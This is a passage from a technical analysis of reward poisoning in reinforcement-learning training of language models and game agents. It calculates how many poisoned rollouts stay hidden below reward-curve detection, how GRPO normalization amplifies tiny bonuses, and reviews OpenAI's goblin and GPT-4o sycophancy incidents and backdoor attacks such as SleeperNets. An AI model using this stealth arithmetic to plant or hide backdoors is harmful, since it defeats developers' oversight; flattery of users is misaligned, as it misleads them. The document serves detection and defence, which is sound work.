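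The calculation also assumes that the run grows by adding clean tasks. If the developer instead repeats the same 8,200 maths tasks more often, poisoned rollouts increase in proportion to clean ones, so the poisoned share stays at 2.4% and the extra reward becomes easier to detect with every pass. As before, the poison must leave the model's skill on clean tasks unchanged.

A perfect baseline is the assumption most favorable to detection. For a buyer who compares one suspect run with clean runs, the detection limit was 2.8 points at best when the spread between runs was 1 point. The effect of the 8,000 poisoned rollouts falls below that limit once the run has more than 200,000 rollouts in total, so this buyer could miss them in a run the size of Guo and colleagues'.

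A poison can both start to work and stay hidden only in a run large enough that the minimum number of poisoned rollouts is below the maximum. With a bonus of 1 and a rise of 0.7, K poisoned rollouts are hard to detect against a perfect baseline when n, the number of rollouts in the run, exceeds K²/4. A behavior with a starting probability of 0.001 needs about 3,000 poisoned rollouts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and these are hard to detect in a run of more than 2.25 million rollouts. At a starting probability of 0.00001, it needs about 300,000, which are hard to detect only in a run of more than 22.5 billion rollouts, or about 900,000 steps at Xiaomi's batch size. A behavior has to appear far more than once for a model to learn it reliably, so the real requirements are higher. Large runs mainly make it easier to hide behaviors that the model already shows fairly often.

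Adding clean tasks also makes the poisoned ones harder to find by reading. At 40 rollouts per task, a run of 16 million rollouts has 400,000 tasks. Someone who read 200 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing one of the 200 poisoned tasks, compared with 99% in the original maths set. They would have to read about 6,000 tasks for a 95% chance, which is a lot for one person but a small job for a judge model.

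## How a tiny bonus can become a full-strength training signal

The 8,000 poisoned rollouts in the last calculation each earned a bonus as large as the reward for a correct answer. With a bonus a hundredth that size, the average reward shifts a hundredth as much, and detecting the shift takes 10,000 times as many rollouts. But in standard GRPO, the model's learning of the behavior often doesn't weaken a hundredfold, because the method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

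### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO gives each rollout the advantage

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight rollouts of a hard task all fail, but the grader gives one of them 0.01 because it contains a certain word. The group's average reward is 0.01/8, or 0.00125, and its standard deviation is 0.01 × √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.0033. The rollout with the word has an advantage of 0.00875/0.0033, or 2.65. The other seven each have an advantage of −0.00125/0.0033, or −0.38.

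With a bonus of 1, the average would be 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, and the advantages would again be 2.65 and −0.38. The size of the bonus cancels because it scales both the reward's distance from the average and the standard deviation. No rollout in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65 (the square root of 7). When only one of the eight solves a hard problem, that rollout also gets 2.65, so the update reinforces the word as strongly as it would reinforce the correct answer.

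The size of the bonus does not cancel out in a group with four passes and four failures. Without the bonus, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. If one pass contains the word and earns 1.01, its advantage rises to 1.015 and the other passes fall to 0.995, a difference of 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.5 only doubles the 0.01 bonus. Nearly all of that standard deviation comes from the difference between passes and failures.

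| Bonus | Rise in the group's average reward | Advantages when all eight fail | Lead over the other passes when four pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.00125 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.000125 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.002 |

A smaller bonus therefore moves the reward curve less, but it exerts the same training pressure in uniform groups, where all rollouts pass or all fail.

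If all eight rollouts pass and one earns 1.01, the seven without the word each get an advantage of −0.38. Training makes those answers less likely even though they solved the task. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a similar effect from length penalties. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer of above-average length can get a negative advantage.

Several papers on legitimate rewards report the same cancellation. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives it for a small extra reward in groups whose answers all agree, and notes that this reward lets a model learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. *APR* (2026), which penalizes redundant reasoning, reports that changing the size of the penalty may have little effect in groups where every answer is correct.

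*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) correctly shows that the slope of a length penalty cancels out of the advantages for a pair of wrong answers. Its proof also concludes that these advantages grow without limit as the two lengths converge. That can't be right for a pair, because dividing by the pair's own standard deviation always gives advantages of the same size.

An engineer worried about a side reward might lower its coefficient. In uniform groups, that would make the reward harder to see on the curve without weakening its effect on training.

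### How often groups are uniform

If a task has pass rate p, its G rollouts all pass or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, this probability is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50% and 43% at 90%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would all pass or all fail.

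Suppose a word appears in 1% of answers, equally often in right and wrong ones, and the grader adds 0.01 to the reward for it on every task. About 7.7% of groups of eight rollouts will contain the word at least once. If 44% of groups are uniform (all right or all wrong), about 3.4% of all groups are uniform and contain the word, or roughly nine in a batch of 256 tasks. Each of these groups reinforces the word as strongly as a mixed group reinforces a lone correct answer. A mixed group that contains the word reinforces it only 1/100 to 1/150 as strongly, so about 99% of the push toward the word comes from uniform groups.

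If the word spread to every answer, the average reward would rise by 1 point. If only one environment gave the bonus, and it supplied 5% of the rollouts, the average would rise by 0.05 points. Detecting that increase against a known baseline would take about 8 million independent rollouts.

The pressure ends once every answer contains the word, because they all earn the bonus and the differences disappear. As with a backdoor, training can't reward the word until it appears.

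A large advantage also doesn't guarantee a large change in the model. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items and rewarded each recommendation by the share of people who had named it. With up to 40 people per question, an item that one person named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. In one such run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model drifted far from its starting point after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with a control on the length of its lists, trained normally. The paper describes its calculation as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

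### When the bonus stays small

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops uniform groups, as Xiaomi's team did. Whether this also removes the bonus depends on how the filter defines "uniform". Bay and Yearick describe DAPO as discarding groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation, while *APR* describes it as keeping only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. The two rules are equivalent for pass/fail rewards. But the group of eight failures with one bonus has a standard deviation of 0.0033, so the first rule would keep it and the second would drop it. A buyer who relies on this filter should check that it uses correctness, not total reward.

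Filtering by the size of the variance also works. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and trains only on those ranked highest. The group with one 0.01 bonus has a ten-thousandth of the variance of a group with one correct answer, so it would be among the first removed.

A developer can also leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. The advantages in the all-fail group are then 0.00875 and −0.00125, and they are proportional to the bonus. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) names Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has much the same effect, because the batch contains plenty of ordinary passes and failures.

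Removing the division has had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools without it, the model learned to make correct calls as well as it had with the division, but failed to learn the required format. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, got better results without the division. Their reward model gave continuous scores, and the division magnified tiny, noisy differences between answers. Removing it raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 61.1% to 68.1%. With pass/fail rewards in maths, the division made little difference.

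Liu and colleagues' method normalizes each kind of reward separately and then adds the results. If the developer weights the reward for the word at 0.01 after normalizing, the rollout with the word gets only 0.0265 from it. But if the grader gives a bonus of 0.01 and the weight is 1, normalizing raises the bonus to full strength in both mixed and uniform groups. The method therefore protects a buyer only if the buyer sets the weights, and it can't separate out a bonus that the grader has already included in a single total score.

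Other small rewards can weaken the bonus's effect. If a length penalty gives the rewards in an all-fail group a standard deviation of 0.05, the word adds about 0.2 to a response's advantage instead of 3. Many programs also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this offers little protection, because with a constant of 0.000001, the bonus would have to fall to about 0.000003 before the advantages halved.

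A strict pass/fail grader cannot add a small bonus. It could reward the word only by passing a wrong answer or failing a right one. Either error would change the group's average by 0.125, and another grader could catch it. Buyers can enforce pass/fail rewards themselves by converting every reward to 0 or 1 before computing advantages, although they would lose any useful partial credit.

### The dark room experiments

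In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a bonus worth at most 1% of the reward for task success took over training runs in this way. Wang gave agents the bonus for predicting what they would observe next, to help them learn long tasks in which success is rare. No part of the setup was poisoned. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and most of the runs that test the mechanism used one seed.

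The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wang used three environments: ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and HiddenRule-Gym, a synthetic world of rooms and devices with hidden rules.

In ALFWorld, finishing a task earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted a few features of the next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The prediction reward was the change in accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient that was normally 0.1. These changes add up to the difference between the last accuracy and the first, so the prediction rewards could change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

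The table gives average success rates over the last six checks during training. Each check used 32 episodes.

| Model and environment | No prediction reward | Prediction reward | Prediction reward, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, ALFWorld | 20.9% | 0.0% | not run |
| 4B, ALFWorld | 49.5% | 1.0% | 51.6% |
| 8B, ALFWorld | 32.8% | 0.0% | not run |
| 4B, WebShop with 1,000 products | 60.4% | 1.0% | 59.4% |
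| 4B, WebShop with 1.18 million products | 29.2% | 0.5% | not run |

In ALFWorld and WebShop, training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary division. In HiddenRule-Gym, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate was already close to that of random actions, so it had little room to fall.

The collapsed agents made the future easy to predict by moving little and repeating their actions. In ALFWorld, the 1.7-billion-parameter model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. Its predictions were always right because almost nothing changed. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't just stay in a dark room.

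The collapse was self-reinforcing. An agent that repeats itself fails more tasks, so more groups contain only failures, and the prediction reward influences the advantages most in those groups. In two runs where Wang tracked the share of all-fail groups, it rose to 100% and stayed there.

### Was it the division?

Wang ran the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 in either direction, with no trend over the tenfold range, and success ended at 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%. (These advantages can exceed 2.65 because the software normalized the rewards of every step in four attempts together, up to 200 values.)

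The steady size of the advantages is weaker evidence of cancellation than it looks, because the agents also lost 0.1 points for each invalid action. In a healthy 1.7-billion-parameter model, 17.3% of actions were invalid, which would give the penalty a standard deviation of about 0.038. With a coefficient of 0.01, the prediction reward for a single step can't exceed 0.01. So the penalty, whose size didn't depend on the coefficient, may have produced most of the spread in that run, at least early on. Wang acknowledges that the three runs alone can't distinguish the penalty's effect from cancellation.

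The comparisons between runs are more convincing. The ordinary ALFWorld runs had the same penalty and the same division, and none collapsed. When Wang removed only the division, the model with the prediction reward reached 51.6% success, compared with 52.6% for a model with neither, so the reward made little difference once the division was gone. Keeping the division but discarding all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, although success ended about 10 points below the ordinary run.

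The division has to be removed early. When Wang removed it 70 steps after a run's success had first reached zero, success was still zero at all eleven later checks. By then, no attempt succeeded, so the task reward gave the model nothing to learn from.

WebShop gives partial scores, so task rewards within a group are rarely identical, yet the prediction reward still caused a collapse there. Evidently, a small reward can dominate even when task rewards differ, as long as it varies more than the other rewards in the group.

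In another run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied just as much. Success fell to 23.4% but never got stuck at zero. This suggests full collapse requires a reward the model can raise by changing its behavior. An agent can easily make its surroundings predictable by standing still, and a language model can add a word just as easily.

### Why a harmless-looking habit would be harder to see

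The collapse was visible in the success curve, but not immediately. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld peaked at 34.4% at step 25, ahead of the ordinary run at that stage. It started to fall around step 45 and was zero by step 85.

The curve fell because the rewarded behavior, standing still, kept the agent from doing its task, such as putting a plate in a cupboard. But a model can usually add a favorite word or a compliment to a correct answer without making it wrong, so if training rewarded that, the success curve would rise normally while the habit spread.

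Such a habit would be reinforced mostly in uniform groups where every rollout passes, which become more common as the model improves. Unlike the dark room reward, it would not fill the run with failed groups. Wang did not test a reward of this kind, so the prediction rests on the arithmetic of the advantages and on evidence that very small rewards can steer training.

### An early-warning rule

Wang also devised a rule to detect the collapse before success reached zero. It raises an alarm once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to fourteen others.

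It detected all three collapses among the fourteen runs, and did so 73, 53 and 13 steps before success settled near zero. It also raised an alarm for one of the eleven runs that did not collapse. That run had matched the ordinary one during training but scored 38.6% in a larger test, below the 44.1% average for ordinary runs, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

With so few runs, three detections out of three could still mean a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in eleven could mean a false-alarm rate as high as 41%. Wang did not score the rule on five more runs that collapsed after the test.

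A buyer trying to detect a poisoned environment couldn't use this rule directly, because it requires tracking how well the model performs the rewarded behavior. Wang knew that behavior was prediction, but the buyer doesn't know which habit to measure. A habit such as using a favorite word also wouldn't push episodes to their maximum length.

The buyer could still log entropy, but it is unreliable on its own. It fell to 0.04 in one healthy run just before the success rate climbed from 28% to 59%. *RAGEN-2* found that entropy can also stay stable while agents slip into reasoning templates that have little to do with the task.

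### Logging the spread of each reward

A small reward's influence on training depends on how much it varies within each group compared with the other rewards, not on its average. A developer can measure this variation by logging the standard deviation of each reward component within each group.

Suppose half of all answers contain the word that earns 0.01, and 44% of groups are uniform, meaning their answers all pass or all fail. The average bonus is 0.005, or half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice on a reward curve. In a group with four passes and four failures, the bonus accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the variance in reward. In a uniform group, it accounts for all of the variance, unless all or none of the answers contain the word. The bonus would therefore contribute most of the variance in nearly 44% of groups.

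Averaging the standard deviations over the batch would again hide the bonus's effect, because the bonus adds at most 0.005 to a group's standard deviation, while groups with both correct and incorrect answers typically have standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.5. A useful log would record each reward component's share of the variance in each group and count the groups that a supposedly minor component dominates.

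The dark room study had no such log. Its software kept the prediction reward and the invalid-action penalty separate, so Wang could have recorded how much each contributed to the spread. But the runs logged only batch averages, so the coefficient experiment can't show which of the two produced the large advantages.

When a grader is supposed to return only 0 or 1, the total reward is enough to detect a small bonus, because a standard deviation of 0.0033 in a group of eight would mean that the grader is rewarding something else. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) plots each group's average reward against its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, with a line at 0.01 to mark groups with very little variation. On such a plot, groups with one 0.01 bonus would sit below the line, with averages close to 0 or 1. The calculation needs no extra rollouts.

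Many unpoisoned environments also have small rewards, such as length penalties, that would put groups in the same part of the plot. If the supplier's grader reports only a total, the buyer can score correctness independently and subtract that score from the total, but the remainder may still mix several things.

Uniform groups are therefore a convenient place to look for such a bonus. Since all the answers in a uniform group are equally right or wrong, an engineer can compare the ones that earned slightly more with the ones that earned slightly less, and look for what the higher-scoring answers have in common. Over a few hundred groups, a preference for shorter answers or for a certain word would be easy to recognize. Unlike Wang's rule, this comparison would not require the engineer to know in advance what the grader was rewarding.

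## Two unintended side rewards at OpenAI: goblins and flattery

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI discovered that its training had accidentally rewarded two unwanted habits, flattering users and mentioning goblins. Deliberate rewards of the same size would have affected average reward in the same way.

### A reward for sounding nerdy

ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One, "Nerdy", came with hidden instructions to be an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. OpenAI trained its models to follow such instructions by rewarding answers in the right style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists some of the results, including "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens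 are "filthy little goblins".

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

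The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts split the count by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

### The same task with and without the word

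The Nerdy instructions alone could have produced the goblins, since a model trying to be playful may well mention odd creatures. To find out whether training had rewarded them, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare the scores of rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of rollouts on the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

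Comparing answers to the same task matters because answers to some questions, such as those about fantasy games, often mention goblins for good reason. If those answers also tended to score well, a comparison across all tasks would make the word seem to raise scores when the topic was responsible. GRPO also compares answers to the same task, so it can reinforce a difference found this way.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favor. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in about one in 38 audits. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

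The comparison doesn't show whether the word itself or the playful style around it raised the score, but the update would reinforce both in either case.

### How the habit reached later models

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned creatures more often without them. OpenAI tracked both rates during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion.

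This spread would have left no trace in the rewards of the other tasks. Creature words earned no Nerdy bonus there, so b was zero in the formula for the shift in average reward, which would have made the shift zero however common the words became.

The habit also passed from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful answers earn high rewards, some of those answers mention a creature, and the model then mentions creatures more often in later rollouts. Some of these rollouts are used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also led to the discovery of the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

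OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Mother Jones credits Wired with first reporting that instruction, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

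A buyer who drops a poisoned environment could have the same problem. If rollouts from it are already in a fine-tuning set, the next model can learn the habit from them without training in that environment.

### One word in 10,000 answers

OpenAI published the relative rise in the use of "goblin" but not how common the word was before. Suppose the share of answers containing it rises from 0.4% to 1.1%, an increase of 175%, and each of those answers earns an extra 0.05 in reward. Nothing else about the model changes, and the standard deviation of a single reward is 0.5. A monitor samples 10,000 independent answers from before the rise and 10,000 from after it.

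| | Share of answers with the word | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.70 points | 0.035 points |
| Standard error of the change | 0.12 points | 0.71 points |
| Change in standard errors | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Answers needed in each sample for an 80% chance of detection | about 2,400 | about 32 million |

Across the same 20,000 answers, the change is plain in the word count but not visible in the average reward. The bonus is a twentieth of a full reward, so the average moves a twentieth as far as the word count. The average is also about six times as noisy because it varies with whether answers are right, which doesn't affect the word count. Together, these differences make the word count about 116 times as sensitive to the change.

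The real bonus may have been larger, since OpenAI calls the rewards for creature metaphors particularly high. But even a bonus of 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer, would move the average by only about one standard error in this example, because so few answers contain the word. A small bonus could still have taught the habit if the training divided advantages by each group's spread, which enlarges small differences in reward. OpenAI does not say which method it used.

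A separate curve for the Nerdy reward would show a larger rise. If the 1.1% were concentrated as heavily as the goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, about 29% of Nerdy answers would contain a goblin. At 0.05 each, these answers would raise the average reward under the Nerdy instructions by 1.5 points. That might be measurable, but the engineers were training the model to earn more of this reward, so the rise would look like success.

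### Choosing what to count

A word count helps only if it tracks the right word. At OpenAI, a researcher had noticed the goblins, but a monitor could also count every word. To test 50,000 different words while keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it would need a threshold of about 4.9 standard errors. The goblin result in the example would exceed that threshold.

Interpreting the list of alarms would be harder, because training is supposed to change how a model writes, and many words become more common for good reasons. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the situation needs. They recommend comparing a model's text with writing for a similar purpose and audience, and adjusting for length, since a longer answer has more room for any given word. They also suggest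 a second count that includes only the answers in which a reader judges the expression unnecessary, which would have excluded most mentions of frogs by OpenAI's models.

A count from too few answers can miss the habit. The day after the Codex instruction attracted attention online, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested five GPT models with ten answers per prompt. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it chose "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. *Goblin Mode* concluded that the evidence counted against the habit being an artifact of training, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation when it appeared.

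Zero mentions in ten answers is compatible with any rate up to about 26%. At the invented rate of 1.1%, a set of ten answers would mention a goblin only about one time in ten, and it would take about 270 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The prompts also asked about creatures directly, whereas the habit appeared mostly in metaphors about other things. Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, had far more text to count. The same article quotes Arena's staff as saying that their traffic confirmed the trend.

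OpenAI's text and captions describe how often the models used the words, but they don't describe a reward curve. OpenAI does contrast the goblins with faults that show up as a collapsing evaluation or "a spiking training metric", which suggests that no curve gave an obvious warning. However, a slow rise of a point or so would not have been a spike. The claim that the average reward showed no clear sign of the fault is therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from how OpenAI found the fault.

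### A preference with no word to count

A word count would also miss some learned preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) deliberately planted one. They used GRPO to train two small models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, to write lists of numbers or invented syllables. A judge model that they had instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal scored the lists. Any list that broke the rules, for example by naming one of the animals, received the lowest reward in its group.

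They paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favorite animal. After 80 steps, they measured the probability each model assigned to the two animals' names. The difference between the paired runs was statistically significant, after correction for the number of tests, in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, task and animals. All 17 differences matched the judges' preferences.

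The judges' preference accounted for only a few percent of the variance in the rewards. To check that this small part caused the transfer, Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores in two of the combinations. The transfer disappeared, although the models changed as much overall as they had with the full reward.

In these runs, a monitor would not have found the preference by searching the training outputs for animal names, but the lists carried faint traces of it. Judges of the syllable lists favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and some judges of the number lists preferred larger numbers while others preferred smaller ones. But the changes that the paired runs had in common varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the animal's effect, so Kim and Choi needed the matching run to isolate that effect, whereas a buyer would have only the suspect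 run.

The effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two names by about 7%, and there was only weak evidence that it changed which animal a model named in its own answers. In the main experiment, the judge was the student's base model. When Kim and Choi used judges from another model family, they detected no transfer in any combination, so a supplier with a different model might not be able to plant a preference this way. With judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of twelve combinations showed a significant shift at the end of training, but two of those six moved away from the judge's preference.

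### Flattery in GPT-4o

The earlier accident involved a habit that no single word identifies. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning its responses were too geared toward pleasing the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

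OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

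Before the launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy evaluation that could confirm this. It decided to launch because users had reacted well.

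By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests failed because they measured whether users liked the answers, and users may like flattery. More data can reduce the noise in a reward curve, but a larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely and made the case for launching look stronger. Wu and colleagues describe a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants that similarly found people preferred and trusted assistants that validated their behavior. This advice also made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a dispute.

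### When harmless changes add up

Changes that look safe separately can reward flattery when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward gives a flattering answer 0.10 less than a plain one, and two proposed changes each give it 0.06 more. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.04 less than the plain one. With both, it scores 0.02 more, so training begins to encourage flattery.

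If flattering answers then rise from 10% to 60% of the total, the average reward goes up by 1 point. Repeated runs can differ by that much, and engineers hope to see an increase anyway. Separate curves for the three signals would show the primary reward falling by 5 points and each of the others rising by 3. The fall in the primary reward would be the useful warning, unless ordinary learning raised that reward by as much over the same period.

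The previous version's reward curve would be a poor reference for the total, because adding a reward signal changes the scale.

OpenAI publishes no reward curves for this update either. Its list of pre-launch checks includes evaluations, hands-on testing and A/B tests but doesn't mention training rewards. The case shows that a model can have an unwanted habit despite good evaluation scores and satisfied users, but not how the reward curve behaved. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report any runs in which it removed one change at a time. As *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* observes, outsiders know more about the decision to launch than about how the flattery arose.

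A controlled experiment supports the point about evaluations. Wu and colleagues report that when researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard benchmarks held steady. The models also affirmed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness.

### Measuring flattery directly

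Counting phrases like "great question" would catch only some flattery. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can flatter in a single original sentence, or repeat stock phrases while correctly rejecting a false claim. A test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation justified. One method is to challenge a model's correct answer without offering new evidence and record whether the model abandons the answer.

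After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavior or personality problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

Anthropic now publishes an automated audit of this kind. Wu and colleagues report that it scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores better, over roughly 4,000 investigations per model. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77. If the investigations are independent, this difference of 0.17 is about three standard errors even with the largest spread of scores that the scale and averages allow. An audit of this size can therefore detect fairly small changes in flattery, but its scores can't be converted into the share of everyday conversations that contain it.

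## Backdoored game-playing and driving agents with normal returns

Researchers had planted backdoors in much smaller agents for years before Guo and colleagues did so in language models. These agents play video games, drive simulated cars or trade on past market prices, and they usually start training with no skills. Researchers treat a backdoor as hidden if the poisoned agent earns about as much reward as a clean one, so their papers let us compare how different poisons with the same aim affect reward.

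### Return as the measure of stealth

A game-playing agent sees a state, such as the current picture on the screen, chooses an action and receives a reward. It repeats this until the episode ends. Its episodic return is the sum of the rewards from one episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the second, and γ is a discount factor just below 1.

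The trigger is typically a small pattern in a corner of the image, and the planted behavior is one fixed action, called the target action. A driving agent might turn right whenever it sees the pattern, even on a left-hand bend. An attack succeeds if the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed were the first such backdoors, in six Atari games. Their method gave the agent a fixed reward when it responded to the trigger as intended and an equal penalty when it did not. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, could be enough. With the trigger on screen in Breakout, a clean agent lasted an average of 723 steps before losing a life, and a backdoored one lasted 24. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents scored about as well as clean ones.

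In one version of the experiment, the attacker supplied a tampered environment that could change what the agent saw and the rewards it received, but not its actions. Kiourti and colleagues point out that stealth matters more in this version because the customer can watch the training. A supplier of language-model environments is in much the same position as this attacker.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, measured stealth with the benign return ratio:

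benign return ratio = poisoned agent's return / clean agent's return

A ratio of 100% means that the poison has cost the agent nothing on its ordinary task.

### Three methods with the same aim

Rathbun and colleagues tested their method, also called SleeperNets, in six environments: two Atari games, a car race, a highway-merging task, a robot car that has to reach a goal, and Bitcoin trading. They compared it with TrojDRL and with BadRL, a 2023 method that poisons the states where the target action would do the most harm. None of the versions they tested could change the agent's actions. Each figure below is an average over three seeds, with the standard deviation after the ±.

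| Environment | SleeperNets, success | SleeperNets, return ratio | TrojDRL, success | TrojDRL, return ratio | BadRL, success | BadRL, return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 100% | 99.0% ± 0.4 | 57.2% | 91.4% ± 3.6 | 0.2% | 100% ± 0.0 |
| Robot car | 100% | 96.5% ± 25.4 | 86.7% | 81.3% ± 30.9 | 70.6% | 83.6% ± 38.8 |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% ± 18.5 | 97.5% | 100% ± 13.4 | 38.8% | 100% ± 11.5 |
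| Car Racing | 100% | 97.0% ± 6.3 | 73.0% | 26.6% ± 26.1 | 44.1% | 98.1% ± 9.9 |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% ± 24.1 | 99.8% | 97.7% ± 12.2 | 99.3% | 84.4% ± 6.7 |
| Qbert | 100% | 100% ± 12.9 | 98.4% | 100% ± 10.2 | 47.2% | 100% ± 12.6 |

SleeperNets planted its backdoor in every run, and the backdoored agents always earned at least 96.5% of the clean return. TrojDRL, another backdoor attack, left the Car Racing agent with about a quarter of the clean return, a drop that anyone watching the reward curve would notice.

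TrojDRL could also keep returns close to normal on that task. With smaller altered rewards, its return ratio was 96.2%, but its success rate was only 18.1%. SleeperNets reduced returns noticeably when Rathbun and colleagues raised its poisoned share from 0.5% to 5% of states in highway merging. The return ratio fell to 77.4%, with a standard deviation of 36.3 points, which would fit two runs near 98% and one near 35%.

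### What three seeds can establish

The standard deviations in the table are large. The robot car's ratio of 96.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points over three runs, has a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 160%. If the clean runs vary as much, comparing three poisoned runs with three clean ones can detect only shifts of about 58 points or more. SleeperNets could therefore have reduced the robot car's return by a third without this experiment detecting it.

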